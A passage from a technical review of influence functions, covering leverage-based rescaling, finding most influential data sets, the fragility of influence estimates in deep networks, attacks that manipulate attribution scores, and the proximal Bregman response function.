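They could prove that the estimates behave well in only two cases: self-loss, and the prediction of a two-class model after removing copies of one example. In both cases, the effect lies between the influence estimate and a fixed multiple of it, apart from higher-order terms. For copies, that multiple is $1+\sigma_{\max}/\lambda$, where $\sigma_{\max}$ is the largest curvature of the data in any direction and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. If $\lambda$ is a hundredth of $\sigma_{\max}$, the effect could be up to 101 times the estimate. The theory thus allowed much worse rankings than they observed, and they left the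 reason as an open question.

### Leverage and the rescaled influence function

Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, offer an answer based on leverage. In logistic regression, the leverage of an example with features $x_i$ and predicted probability $p_i$ is

$$h_i = p_i(1-p_i)\,x_i^{\top}H^{-1}x_i$$

The leverage $h_i$ measures how much of the curvature in the example's own direction comes from the example itself. As in linear regression, we correct the influence estimate by dividing it by $1-h_i$, which here gives the Newton step for removing that example. With a leverage of 0.9, the uncorrected estimate is a tenth as large as the Newton step.

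Without a penalty, the average leverage is again the number of parameters divided by the number of examples, so the error grows with that ratio. The ratio of features to examples is about 0.006 for Diabetes and 0.8 for Enron. Dogfish has more features than examples, so without a penalty its Hessian would not be invertible. The penalty lowers every example's leverage because it adds curvature that remains when an example is removed.

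The rescaled influence function applies this correction to each example and then adds up the results:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{RIF},S} = \hat\theta + \sum_{i\in S}(H-H_i)^{-1}g_i = \hat\theta + \sum_{i\in S}\frac{H^{-1}g_i}{1-h_i}$$

Here $g_i$ and $H_i$ are the gradient and Hessian of example $i$. The second form holds for logistic regression and similar models, and uses only the inverse Hessian that the ordinary influence function already uses. For the mean, every leverage is $1/4$, so the estimates for removing 10 and 3 become $-2$ and $+1/3$. Each estimate is now exact for a single removal, but their sum is still too small in magnitude for removing both.

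| Method | Change in the mean after removing 3 and 10 |
|---|---|
| Summed influence estimates | −1.25 |
| Summed rescaled estimates | −1.67 |
| Joint Newton step | −2.5 |
| Actual change | −2.5 |

The rescaled estimate accounts for the curvature that each number takes away on its own, but not for what the two take away together.

Rubinstein and Hopkins compared the methods on five two-class problems: dogs versus fish, cats versus dogs, trucks versus cars, spam detection, and natural versus artificial sounds. The datasets had 1,600 to 9,600 examples and 512 to 3,294 features, and the image and sound features came from fixed neural networks. They removed between 0.1% and 5% of the data, choosing examples at random, from clusters, or with high influence scores. The rescaled estimates were mostly close to the retraining results, though less accurate on the sounds. The ordinary estimates were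 typically too small.

Further experiments varied the conditions that should matter if leverage is the cause, and the results fit the formula. On a set of film reviews with 512 features, the two methods agreed when examples far outnumbered features, and the ordinary estimates got worse as the dataset shrank. On the dog and fish pictures, strengthening the penalty brought the two methods back into agreement.

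Leverage also helps to explain the high correlations of 2019. If most examples have similar leverages, the ordinary estimates are all too small by a similar factor, which leaves the ranking intact. The real data on cats and dogs were a counterexample, because different ways of choosing groups produced different relationships between predicted and actual effects. The ordinary estimates no longer put the groups in the right order, although the rescaled estimates still did. Ordinary estimates can therefore rank groups badly even when the model has a single optimum.

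### A mislabelled car

The examples with the highest leverage can be the ones an investigator most wants to find. Rubinstein and Hopkins simulated an attacker who wants to change a classifier's answer on one picture and adds that picture to the training data with the wrong label, such as a car labeled "truck". They trained a truck-versus-car classifier on the poisoned data, then compared the estimated and actual changes in the model's score for the picture when it is removed from the training data.

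The ordinary estimate tended to understate the effect, while the rescaled one came much closer. A model with thousands of parameters can fit one odd picture, and once it does, the picture's gradient is small, which makes the picture look less important than it is. Its leverage is high because little else in the data constrains the model in the direction of that gradient. If the leverage were 0.9, removing the picture would change the score by about ten times the influence estimate.

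Rubinstein and Hopkins argue that such an attack could get past a detector that uses ordinary influence scores. Their experiment supports this only indirectly, because it measured the accuracy of the estimates, not how often a detector with a fixed threshold caught the picture. They do not expect the rescaled version to be a secure defence against poisoning in general.

### How the error grows with the number of removals

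In a later analysis, Rubinstein and Hopkins worked out how the errors scale in logistic regression when the features follow a normal distribution. Suppose someone removes $k$ random examples out of $n$ from a model with $d$ parameters. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the average distance between the influence estimate and the Newton step is

$$\frac{(k+d)\sqrt{kd}}{n^2}$$

and the average error of the Newton step itself is $kd/n^2$. The parameter shift that both are trying to predict has a typical size of $\sqrt{kd}/n$. Dividing by it gives relative errors of roughly

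$$\text{influence estimate: } \frac{k+d}{n} \qquad\qquad \text{Newton step: } \frac{\sqrt{kd}}{n}$$

With 100,000 examples, 100 parameters and one removal, these are about 0.1% and 0.01%. The analysis assumes that $k$ and $d$ are both well below $\sqrt{n}$, so it covers conditions where first-order estimates should be most accurate. It also averages over random groups, and an adversary who chooses the group can cause larger errors.

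In $(k+d)/n$, the ratio $d/n$ is the average leverage, which the rescaled influence function corrects for. The ratio $k/n$ is the fraction of the data removed, and removing data lowers the total curvature even if every leverage is tiny. To correct for this as well, Rubinstein and Hopkins propose multiplying the summed rescaled estimates by $n/(n-k)$. On synthetic data with 65,536 examples and 512 features, and on the film reviews, this doubly rescaled estimate was about as accurate as the Newton step for random removals. Both were much more accurate than the ordinary and singly rescaled estimates, especially when many examples were removed.

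The second correction is designed for large datasets. For the mean of four numbers, it doubles $-1.67$ to $-3.33$, which overshoots the true change of $-2.5$ by a third. For the mean of $n$ numbers, the result is $n/(n-1)$ times the true change, so the overshoot soon becomes negligible as $n$ grows.

### Why the highest scores can pick the wrong set

So far, we have estimated the effect of removing a given group of examples. Often someone wants to find the group instead, such as the ten records that most affect a conclusion or the hundred documents most responsible for an answer. *Testing Most Influential Sets* (2025) defines the $k$-most influential set as the $k$ examples whose joint removal changes a chosen quantity the most. Choosing the $k$ examples with the highest individual scores works for the mean, where all the leverages are equal, but it can fail in a regression with a single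 coefficient.

For a line through the origin with slope $\hat\beta$, Konrad and Kuschnig (2026), in *Finding Most Influential Sets*, give the exact effect of removing a set $S$:

$$\hat\beta - \hat\beta_{-S} = \frac{\sum_{i\in S} x_i r_i}{\sum_{i\notin S} x_i^2}$$

The residual $r_i$ is the vertical distance from the line to point $i$, negative for points below the line. The numerator is a sum of individual contributions. The denominator is the curvature that remains after the removal, and it shrinks as more points are removed. The influence estimate has the same numerator but always divides by the curvature of the full dataset.

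Take the four points A (1, 10), B (3, 8), C (4, 9) and D (3, 0). The least-squares line through the origin has a slope of 2. Suppose we want to lower the slope as much as possible by removing two points. Removing D raises the slope, whether alone or with any other point, so the only pairs to consider are A and B, A and C, and B and C.

| Removed | Influence estimate of the fall | Rescaled estimate | Actual fall |
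|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.229 | 0.235 | 0.235 |
| B | 0.171 | 0.231 | 0.231 |
| C | 0.114 | 0.211 | 0.211 |
| A and B | 0.400 | 0.466 | 0.560 |
| A and C | 0.343 | 0.446 | 0.667 |
| B and C | 0.286 | 0.441 | 1.000 |

A has the highest score of any single point and also the highest actual effect. But the best pair to remove is B and C, and both sets of estimates rank the three pairs in the reverse of their true order. B and C together contribute 25 of the 35 units of curvature, so removing both leaves only 10 units to determine the slope. Hu and colleagues described this amplification for duplicates, and it also occurs here, where the points are not copies of each other.

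Retraining after each removal does not solve the problem. A greedy search removes the most influential point, refits the line and repeats. Here it removes A and then C, and the slope falls by 0.667. It can never put A back. Checking every possible set would find the answer, but the number of sets grows too fast. Konrad and Kuschnig calculate that testing every set of 10 points out of 100 would take about 200 days at a microsecond per set.

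Their algorithm finds the best set without trying every one. It gives each point a score of $x_i r_i + \eta x_i^2$, where $\eta$ weights the curvature that removing the point would take away. It selects the $k$ points with the highest scores, computes the actual effect of removing them, sets $\eta$ to that effect, and repeats until the set stops changing. In the example, $\eta$ starts at 0 and the algorithm selects A and B, whose removal lowers the slope by 0.56. With $\eta = 0.56$, the scores of A, B and C are 8.56, 11.04 and 12.96, so it switches to B and C. Removing them lowers the slope by 1, and with $\eta = 1$ the selection stays the same. Konrad and Kuschnig prove that this procedure always ends at an optimal set. With a million points and sets of 100,000, the algorithm took under 200 milliseconds.

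In two of seven randomized trials of microcredit, removing a single observation reversed the sign of the estimated average effect, and removing 15 was enough in all seven. The greedy search often found a set with nearly as large an effect as the optimal set, though not the same set. In a trial from Mongolia, an early choice kept the greedy search well short of the optimum as the sets grew. *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (2024) also studies natural data with no adversary, and identifies cases where approximate searches fail even though dropping a small fraction of the data would change the conclusion.

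First-order scores can also work poorly for choosing which examples to keep. Heo and colleagues used them to choose subsets of 5,000 images of digits or clothing, then trained small neural networks on the subsets from scratch. These networks did worse than ones trained on random subsets because the highest-scoring images left out whole classes, which the networks then could not learn. Neural networks introduce other sources of error, but this failure comes from scoring each image without regard to the others in the subset.

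The exact algorithm depends on the ratio in Konrad and Kuschnig's formula. It works for a single regression coefficient, including one adjusted for other variables, and for predictions that depend linearly on that coefficient. Logistic regression has no exact ratio of this kind because its curvature changes with the parameters, so finding the most influential set generally requires an approximation, even when the loss has a single optimum.

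## How fragile are influence estimates in deep networks?

Neural networks lack the single optimum that makes influence estimates easy to test in logistic regression. Koh and Liang still reported that the estimates matched retraining results well for a convolutional network with 2,600 parameters. In 2020, Basu and colleagues examined other networks and concluded that this held for few of them. Researchers have argued about their study ever since.

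### Testing the highest-scoring examples

Basu and colleagues used much the same procedure on every dataset. They trained a network, chose a test example, and scored the training examples by their estimated influence on its loss. They then removed the highest-scoring examples one at a time, retrained, and recorded how much the test loss changed. They correlated these changes with the estimates, mainly using Spearman's rank correlation.

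Each retraining run used a warm start, continuing from the already trained parameters. On the smallest dataset this took 7,500 steps, compared with 60,000 for the original training. A cold start, from a fresh initialization, would have taken far more computation. Koh and Liang had also used warm starts.

### Weight decay, width and depth

The smallest dataset was Iris, which has 150 flowers of three species, each described by four measurements. The networks trained on it were small enough that the exact Hessian could be computed. The test covered the top 16.6% of the training examples, which is at most 25 flowers.

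In a network with one hidden layer of five units, the correlation was 0.97 with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, and 0.508 without it. The network without weight decay also needed damping because its Hessian was singular, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of weight decay. Widening a network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. The correlation was also much lower in a network with eight layers than in shallow ones. The largest curvature of the loss rose with depth, and Basu and colleagues suggested that this made the first-order approximation worse.

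The next experiments used larger networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The table gives the Spearman correlations for the 40 highest-scoring training images. "Hardest" is the test image with the highest loss, and "median" is one whose loss is in the middle of the range.

| Network | MNIST, hardest | MNIST, median | MNIST, hardest, no weight decay | CIFAR-10, hardest | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, hardest, no weight decay |
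|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small CNN | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.35 | – | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.64 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.69 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.14 |

The small CNN is the kind of network that Koh and Liang used. LeNet has 44,000 parameters, and the VGG and ResNet models are much larger. On MNIST, the correlations mostly fall as the networks get bigger, and weight decay raises them for every network. The CIFAR-10 results are less consistent, and three networks (VGG13, VGG14 and ResNet18) have higher correlations without weight decay than with it.

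Each number in the table comes from a single test image and 40 removals. If we treat the 40 as independent, a measured correlation of 0.5 is compatible with a true value from about 0.22 to 0.70. Chance is unlikely to explain LeNet's fall from 0.69 to 0.09 on CIFAR-10, but it could explain ResNet18's rise from 0.42 to 0.69. The exceptions are therefore weak evidence that weight decay harms the estimates, though they count against treating it as a general remedy.

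The right amount of weight decay also seems to depend on the network. For the small CNN, the correlation began to fall once the penalty factor exceeded 0.01. In another experiment, with a deeper network, raising the factor from 0.03 to 0.075 increased the correlation from 0.47 to 0.72. All the networks in the table that used weight decay had a factor of 0.001, which Basu and colleagues mention as a possible reason for the variation between them.

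Results on harder datasets were worse. For a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of photograph, the Spearman correlation was 0.11 over several test images. For a ResNet50 on ImageNet, with 1.2 million training images, correlations were below 0.15 for both of the test images examined. Removing groups of images did not help much. For ResNet18, correlations for groups of different sizes ranged from 0.01 to 0.21 on MNIST and from 0.01 to 0.18 on CIFAR-100.

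### The choice of test image and training examples

Even for one trained network, the accuracy of influence estimates depends on the prediction. With the small CNN trained on a tenth of MNIST, the correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 across test images, all of which had high loss. A researcher who tested only one image could have concluded that the estimates work or that they fail.

The choice of training examples matters too. On the same network, Basu and colleagues also removed 100 training images with scores around the 30th percentile, and the correlations dropped sharply. Some of this drop is expected, because these images have similar scores and small errors are enough to reorder them. The drop may not matter to someone who only wants to find the most influential images.

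However, testing only the top-ranked images can hide a more serious error. Removing some other image might change the prediction a great deal even though its influence estimate is close to zero. Because nobody retrains without that image, the correlation can still be high. A mislabelled picture that the network has learned to fit, like the car labelled "truck", could be such a case. A high correlation among the top 40 shows that the estimates order those images well, but not that they are the 40 whose removal would change the prediction most.

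### Approximating the inverse Hessian

Influence estimates for large networks use an approximate inverse Hessian, which is another possible source of error. Basu and colleagues compared the exact inverse with the stochastic method used by Koh and Liang on the Iris dataset. The stochastic method gave slightly lower correlations, and its error was larger in deeper networks. But correlations also fell with depth when they used the exact inverse, so the approximation cannot fully explain the decline.

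Computing the inverse Hessian exactly still requires choosing a damping constant. *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (K and Søgaard, 2021) computed the exact inverse for a simple convolutional network and found that small changes in this constant changed the influence scores a lot.

Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) studied the approximation more systematically in *Better Hessians Matter*. They trained small networks on 1,617 images of digits and compared several versions of the Hessian using the linear datamodeling score (LDS). To compute an LDS, researchers take many random subsets of the training data and add up the attribution scores of the examples in each one to predict how a model trained on that subset will behave. The LDS is the rank correlation between these predictions and the behaviour of models actually retrained on the subsets. Hong's team used 100 subsets,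 each containing half the data, and 50 random seeds, for about 5,000 retraining runs per setting.

More accurate Hessians generally gave better scores. The exact Hessian and the Gauss–Newton Hessian scored highest, followed by a Gauss–Newton Hessian that treats the layers as independent, then EK-FAC, then K-FAC, an older and cruder version of EK-FAC. The simplification that lowered scores most depended on how long the network had trained. In an eight-layer network after 10 passes through the data, switching from the exact to the Gauss–Newton Hessian accounted for 72% of the drop in LDS between the exact Hessian and K-FAC. After 1,000 passes, it accounted for only 5%, and treating the layers as independent accounted for the largest share, 47%.

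These were small, fully connected networks, and Hong and colleagues warn that the ranking of the methods may not hold for larger models. *Towards Robust Influence Functions with Flat Validation Minima* (2025) proposes a different cause, the sharpness of the loss on validation data around the trained parameters. If that is right, computing the inverse Hessian more efficiently will not make the estimates reliable unless they are also corrected for sharpness.

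### Repeating the Iris experiment

The most direct challenge came from *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023), which repeated the Iris experiment 50 times for each network size and found no statistically significant effect of width or depth on the correlation. The paper attributes the disagreement to the earlier study's lack of statistical testing. The largest curvature increased with width and depth, as in the earlier study, but the correlations did not fall.

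Their experiment differed from the original. Epifano and colleagues retrained only the last layer and computed influence only for that layer's parameters, a restriction that Basu and colleagues do not describe. They also removed the 40 training flowers with the highest loss instead of those with the highest influence scores. When the earlier layers stay fixed, training the last layer amounts to logistic regression, which has a convex loss. This removes much of the difficulty that depth is supposed to cause. The repetition is therefore good evidence that a single run on Iris is unreliable, but weaker evidence that depth is harmless when the whole network is retrained.

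The critics' results on larger models largely matched those of the original study. They tested a small fully connected network, LeNet and VGG13 on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with ten repetitions each. Only the small network on MNIST had a significant correlation, and performance fell sharply as the number of parameters grew.

Later work does not support the original claim that wider networks give much worse estimates. Bae and colleagues found that the error from the first-order approximation shrinks as a network gets wider, which fits other evidence that wide networks behave more linearly. In experiments by Hong and colleagues, width made little difference to the LDS.

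How depth affects influence estimates remains unsettled. Bae's team saw no strong relationship between depth and the sources of error they measured, whereas Hong's team found that influence estimates scored lower in deeper networks with every version of the Hessian. The results could both be right, because Bae's team measured distances between network outputs after removing single examples, while Hong's team measured rankings after removing half the data.

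The evidence that weight decay improves influence estimates has held up better. Epifano and colleagues got more accurate estimates on Iris with regularization, and Bae and colleagues found that stronger weight decay reduced every source of error they tracked. A likely reason is that the penalty makes the training objective behave more like a convex one.

### Is the retraining test itself sound?

Epifano and colleagues also argue that the validation procedure may have caused the apparent fragility. Among other things, they criticize Spearman's correlation for comparing only the order of the effects. They show two networks with a correlation of about 0.85. In one, the estimates closely follow the actual changes in loss apart from their scale, while in the other they are far off. Estimates for logistic regression also ranked the effects well but got their sizes wrong. But ignoring size makes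 the test too lenient, so this flaw cannot explain why so many of the correlations were low.

Their complaint about warm starts is more serious. During retraining, the test loss settled smoothly on Iris but jumped around on MNIST, which they take as a sign that the MNIST network had left its original minimum. If so, the supposed ground truth may not measure what the influence function is meant to approximate.

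A warm start can also hide an influence estimate's error about what would happen if the model were trained from the beginning without a training example. For the earlier loss with valleys at $-1$ and $1$, the influence estimate was $-0.99$, but a cold start ended near $1.01$. A warm start from $-1$ would end near $-0.99$ and seem to confirm the estimate, even though a model trained from the beginning without the example would end in the other valley.

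Basu and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They compared the two kinds of retraining, found only small differences between the resulting parameters, and obtained similar correlations with both. Bae and colleagues did not find this agreement when they trained five networks on a tenth of MNIST, removed 20 randomly chosen training images one at a time, and compared the influence estimates with both kinds of retraining.

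| Network | Spearman correlation with cold start | Spearman correlation with warm start |
|---|---|---|
| Two-layer fully connected network | 0.01 | 0.35 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 |

With 20 removals, a correlation has to be above roughly 0.45 or below −0.45 to differ clearly from zero, and none of the cold-start correlations is that strong. The removed images were chosen at random, and most images have little effect, so this is a harder test than ranking the images with the highest scores. But a claim about a model that never saw an image has to be tested with cold starts, and the estimates had no detectable relationship with the cold-start results.

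Bae's team suggest that the earlier study found better agreement because strong weight decay and training to convergence both bring warm and cold starts closer together. Developers often train networks without either. The team also divide the gap between influence estimates and retraining into five parts, and argue that most of it arises because the two measure different quantities, not because the estimates are inaccurate.

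Incomplete training can distort the measured effect of removing an image, even with a warm start. On ImageNet, Basu and colleagues continued training for two more passes without removing anything. The loss fell by 0.679 on one test image and rose by 0.066 on the other, and changes of this size could easily exceed the effect of removing one image in 1.2 million. A shift shared by all the retraining runs would leave their ranking unchanged, but shifts that differ between runs would distort it. K and Søgaard found that even leave-one-out retraining scores barely correlated between runs with different random initializations.

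The low ImageNet correlations therefore do not show how much of the error lies in the estimates. Epifano and colleagues go further and conclude that there is no evidence that influence-based explanations are inaccurate, because the validation is flawed. But the same flaw would undermine the evidence that they are accurate. Claiming that a large network would have behaved differently without an image still requires evidence that the estimates are accurate. Basu and colleagues suggest testing groups of images, whose removal has a larger effect.

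### Small changes to the test image

Influence scores can also be fragile to small changes in the test image, a problem separate from retraining. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) took a network pretrained on ImageNet and trained only its last layer to tell roses from sunflowers, using 1,000 images. They then altered test images too slightly for a person to notice, without changing the predicted class, and checked which training images scored as most influential.

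The attack works because only one part of the influence formula, the gradient of the test loss, depends on the test image. The attacker changes that gradient by shifting each pixel of the test image slightly in whichever direction lowers the scores of the three most influential training images. An image has so many pixels that these small changes add up.

On average, only two of the five most influential training images were still in the top five after the attack, and the rankings before and after were essentially uncorrelated. In one example, the attack increased the network's confidence in the correct label, sunflower, but changed the most influential training images from sunflowers to pink and red roses. Random noise of a similar size lowered the rank correlation only to about 0.8.

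These results don't show that the influence estimates were wrong. Only the last layer was trained, which is close to the setting in which influence functions work best. Ghorbani and colleagues say that the methods they attack correctly measure the network's sensitivity at each input, and they attribute the fragility to the network. Removing the roses might really have affected the prediction for the altered picture more than removing the sunflowers, but they did not retrain the network to check. A list of influential images therefore applies to one exact input and may not explain how the network treats sunflowers in general, or even a nearly identical photograph.

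Small changes in the training data can also reorder the scores. In *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution*, Li, Li and Chen (2025) tried to prove which rankings would survive a slight shift in the training distribution. They studied a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, using scores from TRAK, a gradient-based method related to influence functions. With ordinary distances between data points, they could not guarantee the order of any of the pairs of training examples they compared. When they measured distance relative to how much the network's features vary, they could guarantee the order of 68.7% of the pairs. Much of this improvement comes from changing which shifts count as small. The 0% result comes from a worst-case bound, so it does not mean that every pair would switch places.

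### Manipulating the scores

People have a reason to manipulate attribution scores if money depends on them. Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri (2024), in *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated*, considered a dishonest developer who trains the model and reports the influence scores. For most of the training images they tried, they found altered parameters that moved the image to the top of the ranking while lowering test accuracy by at most three percentage points. They also proved that for some examples, no choice of parameters can manipulate the score in this way.

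This attack targeted logistic regressions on fixed image features, so the vulnerability does not require a deep network with many minima. The attack relies on violating the convergence assumption, because the altered parameters no longer minimize the training loss. Someone with the training data could check whether the parameters minimize the loss, but an unaltered model that had not converged would also fail that check.

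In *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024) studied a scheme that pays the owners of the most influential training examples. Dishonest suppliers could raise their payments to between 1.85 and 6.43 times the original amount by making imperceptible changes to their data. One of the attacks relies on the tendency of many attribution methods to give outliers high scores.

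Gao, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed*, found a similar weakness when several organizations train a model together without sharing their data. One participant could raise its measured contribution by adding synthetic examples to its local training data. In their main experiments, the participant ranked last of ten rose to between second and seventh place, while the shared model's accuracy usually stayed within a few percentage points of its original level.

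The scores in that study were Shapley values and leave-one-out scores for whole participants, not influence estimates. They were calculated by comparing the model's performance with and without each participant's contributions, so a more accurate approximation to removal would not prevent the attack. If the synthetic examples cover classes that the participant's own data lack, leaving that participant out may actually hurt the model more than it would have without those examples. The score can then correctly measure the effect of removal and still be a poor basis for deciding how much the participant's real data are worth.

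## Are influence functions answering a different question?

Bae and colleagues agree that influence estimates match retraining badly in neural networks, but dispute Basu and colleagues' conclusion that this makes the estimates fragile. They argue that the estimates closely approximate something other than retraining. To show this, they divide the difference between cold-start retraining and an influence estimate into five parts. They call three of these (warm start, proximity and non-convergence) gaps, because each is a difference between the correct answers to two different questions. They call the other two (linearization and solver error) errors, because each measures how far a calculation's result is from the quantity it is meant to compute.

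### Starting from the trained model

An influence estimate describes the region around the trained parameters, so it is more like retraining from those parameters (a warm start) than retraining from scratch (a cold start). A network with more parameters than training examples usually has many optima, and the one training reaches depends on where it starts.

Suppose a model has two parameters, the price of a coffee and the price of a cake, and learns them from two receipts. One receipt shows a total of 6 for a coffee and a cake, and the other shows 4 for a coffee alone. Gradient descent from (0, 0) ends at 4 for the coffee and 2 for the cake, the only prices that fit both receipts.

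If we remove the coffee receipt, a cold start from (0, 0) ends at (3, 3), because training on the remaining receipt raises both prices equally. A warm start from (4, 2) doesn't move, because those prices already fit the remaining receipt. The influence estimate is also zero, because the trained model fits the coffee receipt perfectly, so the gradient of its loss there is zero. A model that never saw this receipt would price a coffee at 3 instead of 4, an effect that neither the warm start nor the influence estimate captures. Bae and colleagues call the distance between the cold-start and warm-start results the warm-start gap.

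The proximity gap is the distance between warm starts with and without the penalty that damping adds. For a quadratic loss, early stopping has a similar effect to this penalty, so a damped influence estimate resembles a warm start that takes a limited number of steps.

### The proximal Bregman response function

The non-convergence gap arises when a developer stops training before the loss reaches a minimum. A warm start without an example then both removes the example and continues the training. Bae and colleagues regard the extra training as a nuisance. They argue that, to the extent that it causes the mismatch between influence functions and retraining, influence functions are more useful.

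Their solution is to replace the training loss with an objective that the current parameters already minimize, so that nothing moves unless the example's weight changes. Let $\theta^s$ be the parameters where training stopped, $f(\theta,x_i)$ the model's prediction for example $i$, and $\ell_i(y)$ the loss of a prediction $y$ on that example. For the removal of $z$, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) is

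$$\theta_{\text{PBRF}} = \arg\min_\theta\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n D_i\big(f(\theta,x_i),f(\theta^s,x_i)\big) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}L(z,\theta) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2$$

The sum holds the model's predictions on the training data close to what they were. It measures the change in each prediction with a Bregman divergence, which is the loss at the new prediction $y$ minus the value that a tangent drawn at the old prediction $y^s$ would give:

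$$D_i(y,y^s) = \ell_i(y) - \ell_i(y^s) - \nabla \ell_i(y^s)^\top (y-y^s)$$

This is zero when the two predictions agree, and it is never negative if the loss is convex in the prediction, as common losses are. With the squared loss $\frac{1}{2}(y-t)^2$, it reduces to $\frac{1}{2}(y-y^s)^2$, and the true label $t$ drops out. In effect, the model trains on its own earlier predictions instead of the labels.

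The term $-\frac{1}{n}L(z,\theta)$ favors parameters that give a higher loss on the removed example. The last term is the damping penalty, which keeps the parameters themselves close to their original values.

The PBRF also accounts for the Gauss–Newton Hessian. The second derivative of a network's loss has one part that comes from the curvature of the loss as a function of the predictions. Another part comes from the curvature of the predictions as a function of the parameters, multiplied by the slope of the loss. A Bregman divergence has zero slope at the old predictions, so this part vanishes and only the Gauss–Newton Hessian, $G$, is left. The first-order estimate of the PBRF's parameter shift is then

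$$\frac{1}{n}(G+\lambda I)^{-1}\nabla L(z,\theta^s)$$

Practitioners already use this formula for large networks. *Steering by Influence* (2026) describes the damped Gauss–Newton version as the exact influence on a different object, not an approximation to the classical influence. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* also adopted the PBRF as its target, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, calls it a classical approach.

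Because $\lambda$ is part of the definition, each value defines a slightly different question. The choice may not matter much in practice. The AI Alignment Forum post *If influence functions are not approximating leave-one-out* (Roger, 2023) reports that Roger Grosse, one of Bae's co-authors, said the exact value made no huge difference.

### Five answers for one unfinished model

Estimating the mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10 is simple enough to allow an exact comparison of these definitions. Suppose gradient descent starts at 0 and the developer stops it at 1, a quarter of the way to the mean, which is 4. The table gives the effect of removing the 10 under five definitions, with no damping.

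| What we compare with the unfinished model | Effect of removing the 10 |
|---|---|
| The same number of steps from 0, without the 10 | −0.5 |
| Training on from 1 to convergence, without the 10 | +1 |
| Training on from 1 with and without the 10, and taking the difference | −2 |
| PBRF | −3 |
| Influence estimate | −2.25 |

The ordinary warm start gives the wrong sign. The parameter rises from 1 to 2, but only because training continued, and it would have risen to 4 with the 10 still in the data. The PBRF gets the sign right, which supports the complaint that extra training distorts the warm-start result.

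But a developer who asks what the same training run would have produced without the 10 needs the answer in the top row, and the PBRF overstates that effect sixfold. A damping constant of 3.75 would happen to make the PBRF correct, but finding that value requires knowing how far the original training had got.

The difference between $-3$ and $-2.25$ is the linearization error, which comes from following a tangent to the PBRF instead of the PBRF itself. Solver error is any further inaccuracy from approximating the inverse Hessian. Gaps and errors are not always clearly distinct, because the stochastic method that Koh and Liang used adds some damping when it stops early. They found this method more accurate than conjugate gradients, but Bae and colleagues traced the difference to Koh and Liang's software, which used a different damping strength for each method.

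### How large is each part?

To measure the five parts, Bae and colleagues trained a network, picked 20 training examples at random, and retrained for each one under every definition in turn. The warm starts and the PBRF runs took half as many passes through the data as the original training. Bae and colleagues then measured the average distance between the outputs of successive models on the training data. The table gives each distance as a percentage of the sum of all five.

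| Network and data | Warm start | Proximity | Non-convergence | Linearization | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, FashionMNIST | 78.8 | 10.2 | 10.8 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Autoencoder, MNIST | 44.3 | 30.6 | 24.4 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| LeNet, MNIST | 44.8 | 32.5 | 22.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| AlexNet, MNIST | 99.0 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| VGG13, MNIST | 35.4 | 23.4 | 41.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ResNet-20, MNIST | 33.0 | 30.2 | 36.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
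| Small language model, Penn Treebank | 36.5 | 19.4 | 38.9 | 3.2 | 2.1 |

The three gaps make up nearly 95% of the sum for the language model and more than 99% for every other network in the table. For logistic regression, all five distances are zero to three decimal places. The percentages are only a rough guide, since distances in different directions can partly cancel, and taking the steps in a different order could change each one's share.

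A small linearization distance doesn't prove that the estimates are accurate either. Removing one image from thousands hardly changes the outputs, so an error could be tiny compared with the warm-start gap but as large as the effect of removal. The correlation between predicted and actual changes in test loss is better evidence. For logistic regression, influence estimates and leave-one-out retraining had a Pearson correlation of 0.999. For a multilayer perceptron, the correlation was 0.032 with leave-one-out retraining and 0.974 with the PBRF.

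The larger networks showed the same contrast. Pearson correlations with the PBRF ranged from 0.81 for ResNet-20 to 0.99 for AlexNet. The rankings were less consistent, and LeNet's Spearman correlation with the PBRF was only 0.52.

These results are for removing single examples. When Bae and colleagues removed larger shares of the data, the linearization error rose sharply and the warm-start gap also grew. More damping reduces both errors but widens the proximity gap. A researcher can therefore make influence estimates look more accurate as approximations to the PBRF by choosing a PBRF that is further from retraining.

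### Is the PBRF too convenient a target?

In *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024) make the related objection that the PBRF relies on a non-standard objective tailored to be closer to influence functions. The derivation supports this, because the PBRF objective's curvature is exactly the Gauss–Newton Hessian, which suits an influence estimate that uses the same Hessian.

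Bae and colleagues had partly tested this themselves with a method that keeps the ordinary training loss. They continued training the finished model twice, once with all the data and once without the example, and took the difference. This difference corresponds to the $-2$ in the table for the unfinished mean. They compared the results with influence estimates that used the ordinary Hessian instead of the Gauss–Newton Hessian. The table gives the Pearson correlations for fully connected networks. Concrete and Energy are small regression datasets.

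| Dataset | Warm start | Difference of two runs | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 0.24 | 0.52 | 0.85 |
| Energy | 0.44 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| MNIST | 0.21 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
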